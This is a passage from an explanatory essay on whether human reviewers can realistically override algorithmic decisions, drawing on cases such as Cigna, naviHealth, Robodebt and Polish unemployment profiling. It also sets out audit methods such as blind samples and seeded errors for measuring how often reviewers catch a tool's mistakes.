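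If the city insists on a second signature for releases, it can limit the damage by cutting the form to one sentence, stopping the timer when Paul submits it, and treating the release as approved if the team leader hasn't objected by the end of the next working day. She could still stop a bad release, but failing to respond would no longer suspend Irene's benefit.

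## Time, targets and blame

The city's model rule lets Paul release Irene's payment on his own authority if he can point to a fact that a colleague could check. A manager who wanted fewer releases could discourage them without changing the rule. She could double Paul's caseload, score him on how often he agrees with the tool, or discipline the next reviewer who releases a false claim. An auditor who read only the rule would not see any of these changes.

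### Too little time to look

A long queue can leave reviewers with only enough time to accept recommendations, but an organisation can also design a review to take almost no time.

In March 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reviewed claims. Cigna's software, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on a list of those that justify the test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor, because many states require a doctor to review a denial on medical grounds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

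Former employees said that the Cigna doctors signed denials in batches without opening the files, and one of the employees recalled submitting 50 in ten seconds. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay many small claims. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the design of the system, said that reviewing every denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

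Patients could appeal, but Cigna predicted in one document that only 5% would. At that rate, patients would have appealed about 15,000 of the 300,000 denials. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, appealed the denial of his $350 claim for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

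In a public reply, Cigna described PxDx as simple sorting technology that uses no algorithm or AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna said that 94% of the claims are paid automatically, and that nobody goes without care because the check happens after treatment. It said that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a different code, and that most patients owe nothing extra. It also said that its medical directors review the mismatched claims and have no incentive to deny them.

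Several of these points limit the harm, but the 94% has little to do with the complaint. Claims paid by the software don't need a doctor, and the complaint is about how doctors handle the rest. If nobody read the file after a claim was flagged, it also makes no difference to the patient whether the tool that flagged it counts as an algorithm.

Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. In a federal court in California, Cigna argued that doctors' control over PxDx satisfied this promise, but Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading on 31 March 2025. He found that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Courthouse News reported that he was ruling on Cigna's request to dismiss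 the case, so he was assessing the patients' allegations and made no finding about what the doctors did.

The case is still far from a verdict. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm. The parties were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) they proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can go ahead as a class action.

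Three of the original plaintiffs lost most of their claims because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had never handled their bills. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports more widely that patients often can't prove an algorithm was involved. The insurer has the logs, so a denial letter could name the tool that flagged the claim.

Reviewers who do open the file can also run short of time. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the work of Debby Day, who decided whether Cigna would pay for drugs and operations. Nurses, not software, made the recommendations she reviewed. A monthly dashboard in 2022 listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. The reporters inferred that a doctor's score was the number of cases multiplied by the allotted minutes, divided by the time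 worked. This formula matched 87% of the scores exactly. In 2020 Day's managers had told her to raise her score to 70% or risk dismissal. If every case were allotted four minutes, a score of 70% would require finishing one every 5.7 minutes on average.

Day spent longer than that because she kept finding mistakes. One nurse had recommended refusing a neck scan as unnecessary when the injury was to the patient's hip. Catching the error lowered Day's score because it took time. Cigna disputes this account. It says it doesn't allow doctors to rubber-stamp recommendations, that the dashboard was mainly for planning staff numbers, and that approving every request would be quicker than denying them. But Day and another former Cigna doctor said that doctors didn't have to write their own denials because the nurses supplied the wording, which made denial the quicker choice.

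Speed has also become an issue in war. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, the military used Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

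We can't work out how long anyone spent on the school from the rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, because many teams can work at once and may have prepared targets beforehand. One reported cause is that officers ignored a warning, in which case they already had the information they needed. Another is that they worked from an old image, and they might then have approved the strike even with an hour to study it.

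An auditor can use timestamps to detect time pressure in an office. She first times a careful colleague to learn the shortest time in which anyone could read a typical file, then counts the decisions that took less. Many decisions logged in the same second indicate that they were made as a batch. She can also compare override rates on busy and quiet days. If Paul's team overrides 12% of flags on quiet days and 4% on busy days, and the claims are similar, the team is probably missing errors when it is busy. A file that stays open for 20 minutes may still be unread, since Paul could have been away from his desk.

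### Targets built on the tool's prediction

A target can influence even a reviewer who has plenty of time. naviHealth manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage insurers, private companies that cover older and disabled Americans at public expense. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million others in its database and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

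Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained documents setting performance goals for naviHealth's case managers. The 2022 goal was to keep the total days a case manager's patients stayed within 3% of the total the tool had predicted. In 2023 the goal was 1%, so if the tool predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them.

That leaves very little room for longer stays. One case manager had 27 patients, including a man for whom the tool predicted 17 days. If it had predicted 17 days for all of them, the total would be 459 days and the allowance less than five. A single patient who needed ten more days of intravenous antibiotics would use more than twice the allowance, and the case manager could meet the target only if other patients left earlier than predicted.

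Case managers would often miss the target by chance alone. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but individual stays differ from them with a standard deviation of five days. With 27 patients, a case manager who did everything correctly would exceed the 1% limit about 43% of the time. The 2023 goal did count short stays, such as those of patients who soon returned to hospital, which would offset some of the long ones.

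Former case managers said missing the target exposed them to discipline, including dismissal. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing goals, including one for length of stay, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. UnitedHealth rejected as false the claims that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives staff incentives to do so. It said medical directors make adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% figure was one of several measures, and that managers did not apply it to individual patients or judge employees on it alone.

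The target could affect patients even if UnitedHealth's description of who decides is accurate. Case managers gathered the records, ran the tool, and chose whether to ask a doctor for more days or recommend ending payment. If a case manager stopped asking for more days, the doctor would have less reason to depart from the prediction, even though nobody had put pressure on the doctor. An organisation that protects only the person with formal authority from such targets therefore protects the wrong person, or at least too few people.

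Patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in November 2023. The judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 9 March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about this kind of care. The records must go back to November 2017 so that the patients' lawyers can compare incentives before and after the tool came into use. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code.

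The same order defers the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage. It cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and the tool. The increase is consistent with the patients' account, but denials would also rise if the company had started to refuse wasteful stays. Ross and Herman's finding that most denials of skilled nursing care are eventually overturned is more troubling, though it covers only challenged denials and applies to Medicare Advantage insurers in general, not UnitedHealth alone.

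By late 2026, the lawsuit had established that the contract claims could proceed and that the staff incentives were relevant to them, but no court had ruled on whether the 1% target led to wrongful denials. In the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to seek class-action status and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the two sides were still arguing in August over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

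An auditor looking for this kind of pressure can start with the formulas for staff bonuses and appraisals. Any formula that includes the tool's output, whatever its intended purpose, rewards staff for agreeing with the tool. The auditor can then plot the differences between outcomes and predictions. People recover at different speeds, so the end dates of nursing-home stays should vary widely around the predicted dates. A tall spike at the predicted date suggests that the prediction is determining when patients are discharged. The spike may also reflect families planning around a date they heard on the first day, so the auditor should check whether patients who left on the predicted date returned to hospital more often than others.

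Organisations need some measure of performance, and counting cases is easy. Day asked her managers how often appeals overturned Cigna doctors' decisions, and said nobody would tell her. That figure would have been a better measure than speed, although it leaves out people who never appeal.

### Discipline for disagreeing

Employers can also discourage overrides by punishing the ones that go wrong. In the override-cost model, this raises the blame for a wrong override but not for following a wrong output.

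Lisa Bannon's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes how Melissa Beebe, a nurse on a cancer ward at UC Davis Medical Center in California, responded to an alert that a patient might have sepsis. She thought the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood results. Hospital rules called for a blood test. Beebe could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but said she would face discipline if she was wrong. She took the blood, although this risked infection and added to the patient's bill.

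Requiring a doctor's approval is reasonable, because untreated sepsis is much more likely to kill a patient than an unnecessary blood test. The threat of discipline is harder to defend. If a doctor has looked at the patient and agreed with the nurse, they have made the decision together. Punishing her mainly teaches other nurses not to ask, since they risk nothing by following false alarms, however many there are.

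In a 2023 survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, also reported by Bannon, 24% said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in the patient's interest. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns on this issue and its members may not be typical, so the 24% is a weak estimate of how common the problem is. The answers suggest that the right to override varies widely between workplaces.

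Amazon's system tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors", according to a 2018 letter from a company lawyer to the National Labor Relations Board, which The Verge published in 2019. Amazon had fired about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in roughly a year. The company told The Verge that supervisors could override the process.

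Both statements can be true, because the warning is issued by default but a supervisor can cancel it. However, a supervisor who keeps cancelling warnings may have to explain the team's numbers to somebody else. To find out whether supervisors were really free to cancel warnings, an auditor would need to know how many they cancelled and what happened to those who cancelled the most.

An auditor can do the same in any office. She lists the past year's wrong overrides and the wrong recommendations that staff followed, then counts how many of each led to a reprimand. If Paul's city reprimanded reviewers for 5 of 20 wrong releases and for none of 60 wrong suspensions, its reviewers have a good reason to suspend. If there are too few reprimands to compare, she can ask staff what they think would happen to them for each kind of mistake, because fear of discipline affects decisions even if the employer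 has never disciplined anyone.

### The work of disagreeing

Workers often describe the pressure to agree with an algorithm as milder than a threat. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed call screeners and supervisors at the Allegheny County hotline. The workers relied on what they knew about a family beyond the data, but felt organisational pressure not to disagree with the score too often. They had been told little about how the tool worked, which made it hard to dispute its scores.

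The pressure did not stop those supervisors from overriding a substantial share of the tool's high-risk recommendations, but it may have affected which ones they overrode. A supervisor who thinks she can disagree only so many times a month will save her overrides for the clearest errors and accept the doubtful recommendations. The override rate would then look healthy, even though the families in the doubtful cases would still lose out. The study was small and qualitative, so it can't establish how often this happened.

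Disagreeing with an algorithm also creates work. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) spent two years observing a child welfare agency where caseworkers collected information about families and entered it into several algorithms. When an algorithm worked badly, it disrupted both the decision and the agency's procedures, and caseworkers had to fix both under the same deadlines as before. Saxena and Guha call this "repair work". If repairing one bad output takes half an hour, a caseworker who does it ten times a week loses five hours. A manager who looks only at the number of families on the caseworker's list will conclude that she is slow.

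The agency also had a simple tool that led to better outcomes. It was designed around the caseworkers' own decisions and an understanding of trauma, and the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly. A city that buys software to save money is unlikely to budget for that investment.

In Finland, officials' discretion shrank without a risk score. Its benefits agency, Kela, can reduce last-resort social assistance when somebody refuses work, but only after considering that person's circumstances. Until February 2026 the law allowed cuts of up to 20%, or 40% for repeated refusals, for two months at a time. In *Challenges for individual assessment in digitalised welfare administration*, Tuomola and Saikkonen compared the law with six versions of Kela's guidelines. Under the 2018 version, the reduced amount was copied by default into later decisions, despite the two-month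 limit.

In August 2023 Kela's guidelines put more emphasis on discretion but dropped the instructions on cuts smaller than the maximum. Since then, reductions have become more common and follow fixed percentages, although the legislature had meant officers to be able to choose smaller ones. The officers work from documents, don't meet the applicants and usually aren't social workers. Tuomola and Saikkonen conclude that discretion granted on paper can remain "largely symbolic" in such conditions. They studied documents rather than officers at work, so they can't rule out other reasons for the increase. Still, their findings suggest it would be useful for Irene's city to check whether staff ever choose the options between the extremes.

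### When blame is fair

Suppose Paul suspends Irene's claim without reading the letter, and she loses her flat. Blaming him implies that he should have acted differently. That is fair only if he knew, or could reasonably have found out, that the suspension was a mistake, and if he could have prevented it without sacrificing more than we can fairly ask of him. Philosophers call these the knowledge and control conditions of responsibility, and trace them to Aristotle. A reviewer with 1,000 files and time for only 667 fails the knowledge condition in many cases through no fault of his own. A reviewer who would be fired for releasing a claim has some control, but he would have to give up his job to use it.

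Here is how the conditions apply to the people described above, if their own accounts or those of their former colleagues are right:

| Person | What they could know | What they could do | What it might cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna doctor signing a batch | That nobody had opened the files | Refuse to sign without them | A lower monthly count |
| naviHealth case manager | That a patient still needed care | Ask a doctor for more days | A missed target, perhaps the job |
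| Nurse who doubts a sepsis alert | That leukaemia could explain it | Ask a doctor to overrule it | Discipline if she was wrong |

The Cigna doctors have the weakest excuse in the table. Ignorance excuses people less when they can see that they are ignorant and that somebody is relying on them. The doctors could not tell which denials were wrong, but they signed them knowing that they had not checked.

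Pressure excuses someone only if it also explains what they did. In a 1969 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that someone can be responsible for an act even if they had no alternative, provided the lack of an alternative was not why they did it. If Paul never reads letters and would have ignored Irene's even with a whole afternoon free, his caseload doesn't excuse him. An auditor can partly test this by checking whether he reads letters on quiet days.

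Organisations are often tempted to skip these questions and blame whoever handled the case last. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its builders. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but operators thought it had closed because of a control panel light, which showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts still blamed human error.

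An operator with little control can still be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Crash investigators criticised both the driver and the company's safety practices. The driver could have watched the road and didn't, and Uber had given one person the tedious job of monitoring a car that seldom required intervention. People could blame Uber more without blaming the driver less.

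Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) examines self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger data and content moderation at Facebook. It describes many such arrangements as "quasi-automation", in which people mostly approve a machine's decisions. Its criteria for real human agency include enough time for the task, suitable qualifications, access to the relevant information, adequate support and the authority to change the outcome. They also cover the operator's legal liability, since someone who may be sued for departing from the system is not free to do so.

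Most of these criteria concern conditions that only the employer can provide. They are also matters of degree, so a court can't use Wagner's list to decide whether four minutes is enough. The list is more useful for deciding whom to question first. The inquiry should start with Paul if he had the letter, an hour and nothing to fear. If he had two minutes, it should start with whoever set the caseload, who could have foreseen the result and changed it without taking a comparable risk.

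### Whether professionals must object anyway

Professionals accept duties that their employers can't cancel. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, requires them to raise concerns when patients may be at risk, and we would not accept a busy hospital as an excuse for a surgeon who operated on the wrong leg. Patients trust a doctor's signature because they assume the doctor won't sign just because of pressure. If workload always excused the person who signed, patients couldn't rely on the signature, and employers could avoid blame for any decision by overworking the staff who approve it.

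This is a good reason to hold the Cigna doctors partly responsible, and it applies more strongly to a doctor than to a benefits clerk, who has less training, less pay and no professional body to turn to. But it assumes that objecting helps. Day objected for years. She wrote to her managers, refused to speed up, and complained to human resources, which replied that her supervisor had to hold everyone to his metrics. She became depressed, took months of leave and retired in 2022. Her care protected only the patients whose files reached her, and other files went to faster colleagues. At naviHealth, employees complained in 2021 that a doctor was ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor admitted that the doctor might not be reading everything they sent, and told them to keep documenting their cases.

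It therefore seems fair to require reviewers to be honest about what they have checked, and to expect more only of people whom the organisation protects when they speak up. Irene's city could make honesty easy by adding a third button to Paul's screen, marked "not reviewed", for him to press when he runs out of time. Payment would continue, and the file would go to the head of benefits with no mark against Paul. She would then have to find another reviewer, raise the threshold or approve the suspension in her own name.

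## Testing whether overrides are realistic

The head of benefits would learn from the "not reviewed" button which files Paul had no time for, but not how often he reads a file, misses the mistake and suspends an honest claimant. She couldn't learn that from the override rate either, although it is the easiest figure for her to get.

### Two offices with the same override rate

Two hypothetical benefits offices each handle 1,000 cases a month with the same tool. In each office, 80 of the tool's outputs are wrong and reviewers override 50 outputs. In the first office, 30 of the overrides correct a mistake, but in the second only 4 do.

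| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs caught | 30 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Catch rate | 37.5% | 5% |
| False overrides | 20 | 46 |
| Errors left after review | 70 | 122 |

The last row comes from a short sum. If W is the number of wrong outputs, C the number that reviewers catch and F the number of false overrides, then:

errors after review = W − C + F

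Review removes ten errors in the first office and adds 42 in the second. The second office's reviewers do no better than chance, because 8% of outputs are wrong and overriding 50 files at random would also catch about four mistakes.

The sum counts all errors equally. Suppose the 80 wrong outputs are all wrongful suspensions, each three times as harmful as a wrongful payment, and a third office gets 20 of its 50 overrides right. The office corrects 20 wrongful suspensions but adds 30 wrongful payments, so its errors rise from 80 to 90 while the harm falls from 240 units to 210. An auditor should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

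A low override rate can mean that the tool is accurate or that reviewers are passive. The share of errors that reviewers catch can't be higher than the override rate divided by the tool's error rate. If reviewers override 1% of outputs and the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, they may be catching every error. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, they catch at most one error in ten.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because people can disagree with a tool out of habit. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested an AI that used ultrasound measurements to detect a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. The AI identified every case that independent experts had confirmed. Without it, the cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases in a sample selected for the study. Their reporting changed little when they had the AI's help. The most experienced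 cardiologists changed their reporting least, and in an override log their disagreement with the AI would have looked like expert vigilance.

### What the office's own records reveal

The easiest tests use data that the case software already collects. A log of which documents reviewers opened is more specific than timestamps. If 120 suspended claimants had each sent a letter and reviewers opened only 45, then 75 people lost their money without anyone reading their explanations. Like timestamps, such a log can prove that no real review took place, but not that a review was thorough.

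The auditor can also split the override rate by reviewer, by group of claimants and by hour of the day. If the office distributes files at random, all reviewers should receive about the same share of wrong flags, so large differences in their override rates come from the reviewers. A rate that falls every afternoon suggests that reviewers are getting tired. Differences between groups of claimants are harder to interpret. If reviewers release 15% of flagged claimants with a permanent address and 5% of those in temporary housing, the tool may be more accurate about the second group, or reviewers may be less willing to believe them.

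Some reviewers will have no overrides at all. If one of them has decided 300 cases, her underlying override rate is probably below about 1%, because someone who overrode 1% of cases would have no overrides in 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The auditor can estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases. For a reviewer with only 30 cases, the limit is 10%, so the absence of overrides is weak evidence of a low rate. Whether a rate below 1% is too low depends on how often the tool is wrong. If 8% of its outputs are wrong, the 300 cases contained about 24 errors, and the reviewer let all of them through.

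The auditor can then check what happens after an override. If the team leader reverses 40 of 50 releases, the reviewers have little real authority, even if she is right each time. If she reverses none, she may trust her staff, or they may have learned to propose only releases that nobody could question. It also helps to have her read 50 decisions that followed the tool, because a supervisor who checks only overrides can move decisions towards the tool but not away from it.

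### A second opinion without the score

The auditor can't determine from any of these records which decisions were right. That requires someone to judge a sample of cases without seeing the tool's output. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a similar arrangement. Two people assess a case at the same time without knowing each other's conclusion, so that neither judgment influences the other.

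In Irene's city, the sample has to mix flagged claims with an equal number of unflagged ones. Paul's team receives only flagged claims, so a colleague who gets a file from the team otherwise knows that the tool flagged it, even if the score is hidden. The mix also lets the city check claims it would normally pay without anyone reading them.

Reviewing a sample of 120 files at 45 minutes each takes 5,400 minutes. Under the earlier model rule, the team had about 1,500 minutes a month to spare, so it could spread the work over six months. Suppose 60 of the files are flagged claims, the blind colleagues would pay 24 of them, and the original reviewers had released 6 of those 24. The estimated catch rate is 25%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 45%.

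The colleagues can also be wrong. The auditor should give some files to two of them separately, because if they disagree on a fifth of the files, part of the apparent failure to catch errors is only a difference of opinion. If the colleagues conclude that the city should be paying someone it has suspended, the city has to reopen the claim. The EDPS points out that sampling finds harm only after it has happened and does nothing for people whose cases were not in the sample.

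### Seeded errors

An auditor who seeds an error knows the right answer because she wrote the file. She might invent a claimant who moved twice because of a flood, attach a letter from the insurer, and give the claim a score of 81. The best basis for such files is the tool's actual mistakes, such as flags the city withdrew on appeal. If the auditor makes the errors too obvious, she will overestimate how many real ones reviewers catch.

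She should include unfair outputs too. EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory AI and others from one designed to be fair. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. Reviewers who are good at spotting a wrong address may still accept a pattern that disadvantages one group.

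If reviewers catch 15 of 60 seeded errors, the catch rate is 25%. The standard error is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 / 60, or about 5.6 percentage points, so the 95% range (1.96 standard errors on either side) is roughly 14% to 36%. Halving the width of this range would take 240 seeded errors. The city may not need that many, because even at 36%, reviewers let most such errors through.

The calculation treats the 60 results as independent. If three reviewers handled most of the files, the real uncertainty is larger. The results are also a poor basis for judging individuals. If six reviewers each see ten errors, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 25% has about a 6% chance of catching none. The chance that at least one of the six catches none is about 29%, even if all of them are equally good.

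A reviewer who released every claim would catch all 60 errors, so the test also needs files in which the flag is right. Suppose the team releases 3 of 60 such files, or 5%. The city's tool flags 500 claims a month, of which 200 are honest. With a 25% catch rate, the team would release 50 honest claims and 15 dishonest ones, and errors would fall from 200 to 165. When a tool makes fewer mistakes, it takes fewer false overrides to cancel the gain from review. In the two offices with 80 wrong outputs in 1,000, a 25% catch rate removes 20 errors, but wrongly overriding 2.2% of the 920 correct outputs would add 20 back.

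Reviewers find it hard to stay alert to rare errors, as EDPS notes, but if they know that some files are seeded tests, they will probably check all of them more carefully. That is good for claimants, but the city shouldn't assume that reviewers will keep catching errors at the same rate after the tests stop.

### Keeping seeded errors harmless

Airport security has a working model in Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments into the X-ray images screeners are watching. It immediately tells screeners whether they found or missed each threat, so they learn from the attempt.

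A benefits office needs more precautions because its decisions set off letters, payments and phone calls:

- The claimant should be fictional. If the auditor uses a real claim with a false score, the city has to decide the real claim separately, and the test copy must have no connection to it.
- The software should block every payment, suspension and letter on a seeded file, and the auditor should try this out before the first test.
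- A careful reviewer may phone the insurer to check the letter. The number on the file should reach the auditor, who can then reveal the test.
- Two people outside the team should keep a list of the seeded files, so that one person's absence doesn't leave a fictional claimant in the records. They remove the files from the city's statistics and from any data that will train the next version of the tool.
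- Test files count as work. Ten wrong and ten correct flags a month take 900 minutes, and if the city doesn't allow for them, real claimants will wait longer.

Staff should know that the city runs such tests, though not when, and that nobody will face discipline over the results. Otherwise reviewers may start releasing doubtful claims to protect themselves, or warning each other about suspicious files.

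Where a few minutes' delay could injure someone, as in an emergency ward, the tests belong in a separate training session. The catch rate there will probably be higher than in real work, because people who know they are in an exercise expect mistakes.

A bad result also creates a duty to past claimants. If the team misses three quarters of the flags that a flood or fire would explain, it has probably suspended real claimants whose flags had the same kind of explanation. The city should search its closed files for those claimants before it arranges any training.

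### Doctors with a failing AI

Seeded errors test whether reviewers catch occasional mistakes. A tool can also get worse overall, for instance after a technical fault. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice this decline.

The 48 participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. For each sound, they received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI with 96% accuracy, but the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten recommendations were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

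The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block the AI was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Their false overrides outnumbered their catches by about nine per 100 sounds. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so every correct answer was a successful override. The participants therefore caught 58% of the AI's mistakes, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

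Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had.

Half the participants, chosen at random, had to give their own classification before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*, and Green lists a version of it among the promising ways to improve oversight. It didn't help here, as those who judged first scored 52% in the last block, while those who saw the recommendation first scored 65%. The two groups' results changed in significantly different ways over the four blocks, but with 24 people in each group, the gap in the last block alone has a 95% range of about −2 to 27 points. The study therefore doesn't establish that judging first does harm, but it does give a reason not to rely on judging first as a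 safeguard.

The first answers do show how the failure happened. Participants' unassisted accuracy held steady, but once the AI became unreliable, their final answers were worse than their first ones because they gave up correct answers of their own. Their confidence in their first answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. An office could record first answers solely to diagnose such failures, and EDPS mentions the practice as a way to detect automation bias in work that isn't urgent.

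The study has several limits:

- Eighteen of the 48 were final-year medical students, and 46% of all participants reported no professional experience.
- They worked in a laboratory on one narrow task, with no patient to examine.
- The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results.
- Half the sounds were abnormal, which was a deliberate choice and not an attempt to match an ordinary clinic.
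- In the last block the sound and the picture of it on the screen came from different recordings, so nobody can separate the effect of that mismatch from the effect of the wrong recommendations.

Real tools usually fail less abruptly, which could make the decline harder to notice.

In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the study, Neely (2026) doubts that a credit officer or claims assessor would do better than doctors who knew they were in an experiment. That may be too pessimistic about some offices. The participants had little to go on except the sound and its picture, while Paul has letters and records that can contradict the score. The Allegheny hotline staff also had such information when a database fault corrupted their scores. But Neely is right that organisations should plant known errors, measure how many their reviewers catch, and set points at which the decision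 must pass from the machine to a person.

Even a reviewer with good files sees only a small part of the tool's output. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers can more easily notice a general decline, because they can follow patterns across many patients. In Irene's city, an analyst who saw monthly flags jump from 500 to 800 could suspect a fault before any reviewer did.

### Asking what an override would cost

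Interviews work best after the other tests, when the auditor has specific decisions to ask about. If she asks Paul whether he is free to override the tool, he will probably say yes, because the rule allows it. She will learn more by asking what happened after his last override, or by showing him a suspension he approved without opening the letter and asking what else he had to do that day. The interviewer should come from outside the office and should not report individual answers to managers.

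She can also ask him to release a test claim while she watches. If he can't find the function, or needs 25 minutes and a colleague's password, she has found an obstacle that a log of completed overrides wouldn't record.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why the reasons matter. From 2016 to 2019, it compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. According to EDPS, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices. Timestamps could have shown how quickly staff worked but not why, so a manager who saw only the timestamps might have sent them for training instead of changing the targets.

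### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a tool that divided unemployed people into three profiles. It scored 24 items, some from the register and the rest from an interview in which a counsellor picked answers from fixed lists. The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes, and they could not appeal.

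Counsellors had the authority to change the profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports from ministry data that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases. Many people have treated this figure as proof that the computer decided, so it is worth asking what each test would add.

The 0.58% figure shows that the tool's result nearly always stood. But 49.3% of counsellors had used the control at least once, so the figure doesn't show that the control was a sham. The two percentages are consistent. There were 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, and if each counsellor had profiled that many people once, 0.58% would be between one and two changes per counsellor.

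We can't tell from this figure how many wrong profiles the counsellors missed. If the tool was wrong about 5% of people, the counsellors corrected at most 12% of its errors. If it was wrong about 0.58%, they could have corrected them all. Only a blind sample could have shown how many they missed. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 44% of job centres told a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work. That hints at missed errors, but a job centre might also call a correct profile useless if it had no help to offer the person afterwards.

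The interview times cast more doubt on whether counsellors could realistically override the profile. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer that counsellors didn't ask some of the questions directly. Few counsellors could have found out in that time whether the profile suited the person.

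Interviews and documents also suggest that counsellors had reasons to avoid overriding a profile. A counsellor who changed one had to type a justification, and she saw a warning, highlighted in green, that the system registered all changes. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider the result in detail and feared repercussions if somebody later questioned a change. In some places, according to EDPS, local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The national average of 0.58% does not show these local differences, since it would include both an office where the manager had banned overrides and one where counsellors used them freely.

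The override rate also excludes any influence counsellors had before the tool produced a result. Homelessness was not among the 22 listed reasons why someone might struggle to find work. One counsellor recorded "too much competition" when a homeless person's main problem was the lack of an address. Some counsellors made sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the score. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas describes three approaches among staff: many let the computer decide, others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and others adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. Counsellors in the last group could influence the result through the answers they entered, and the log would then record agreement with the tool.

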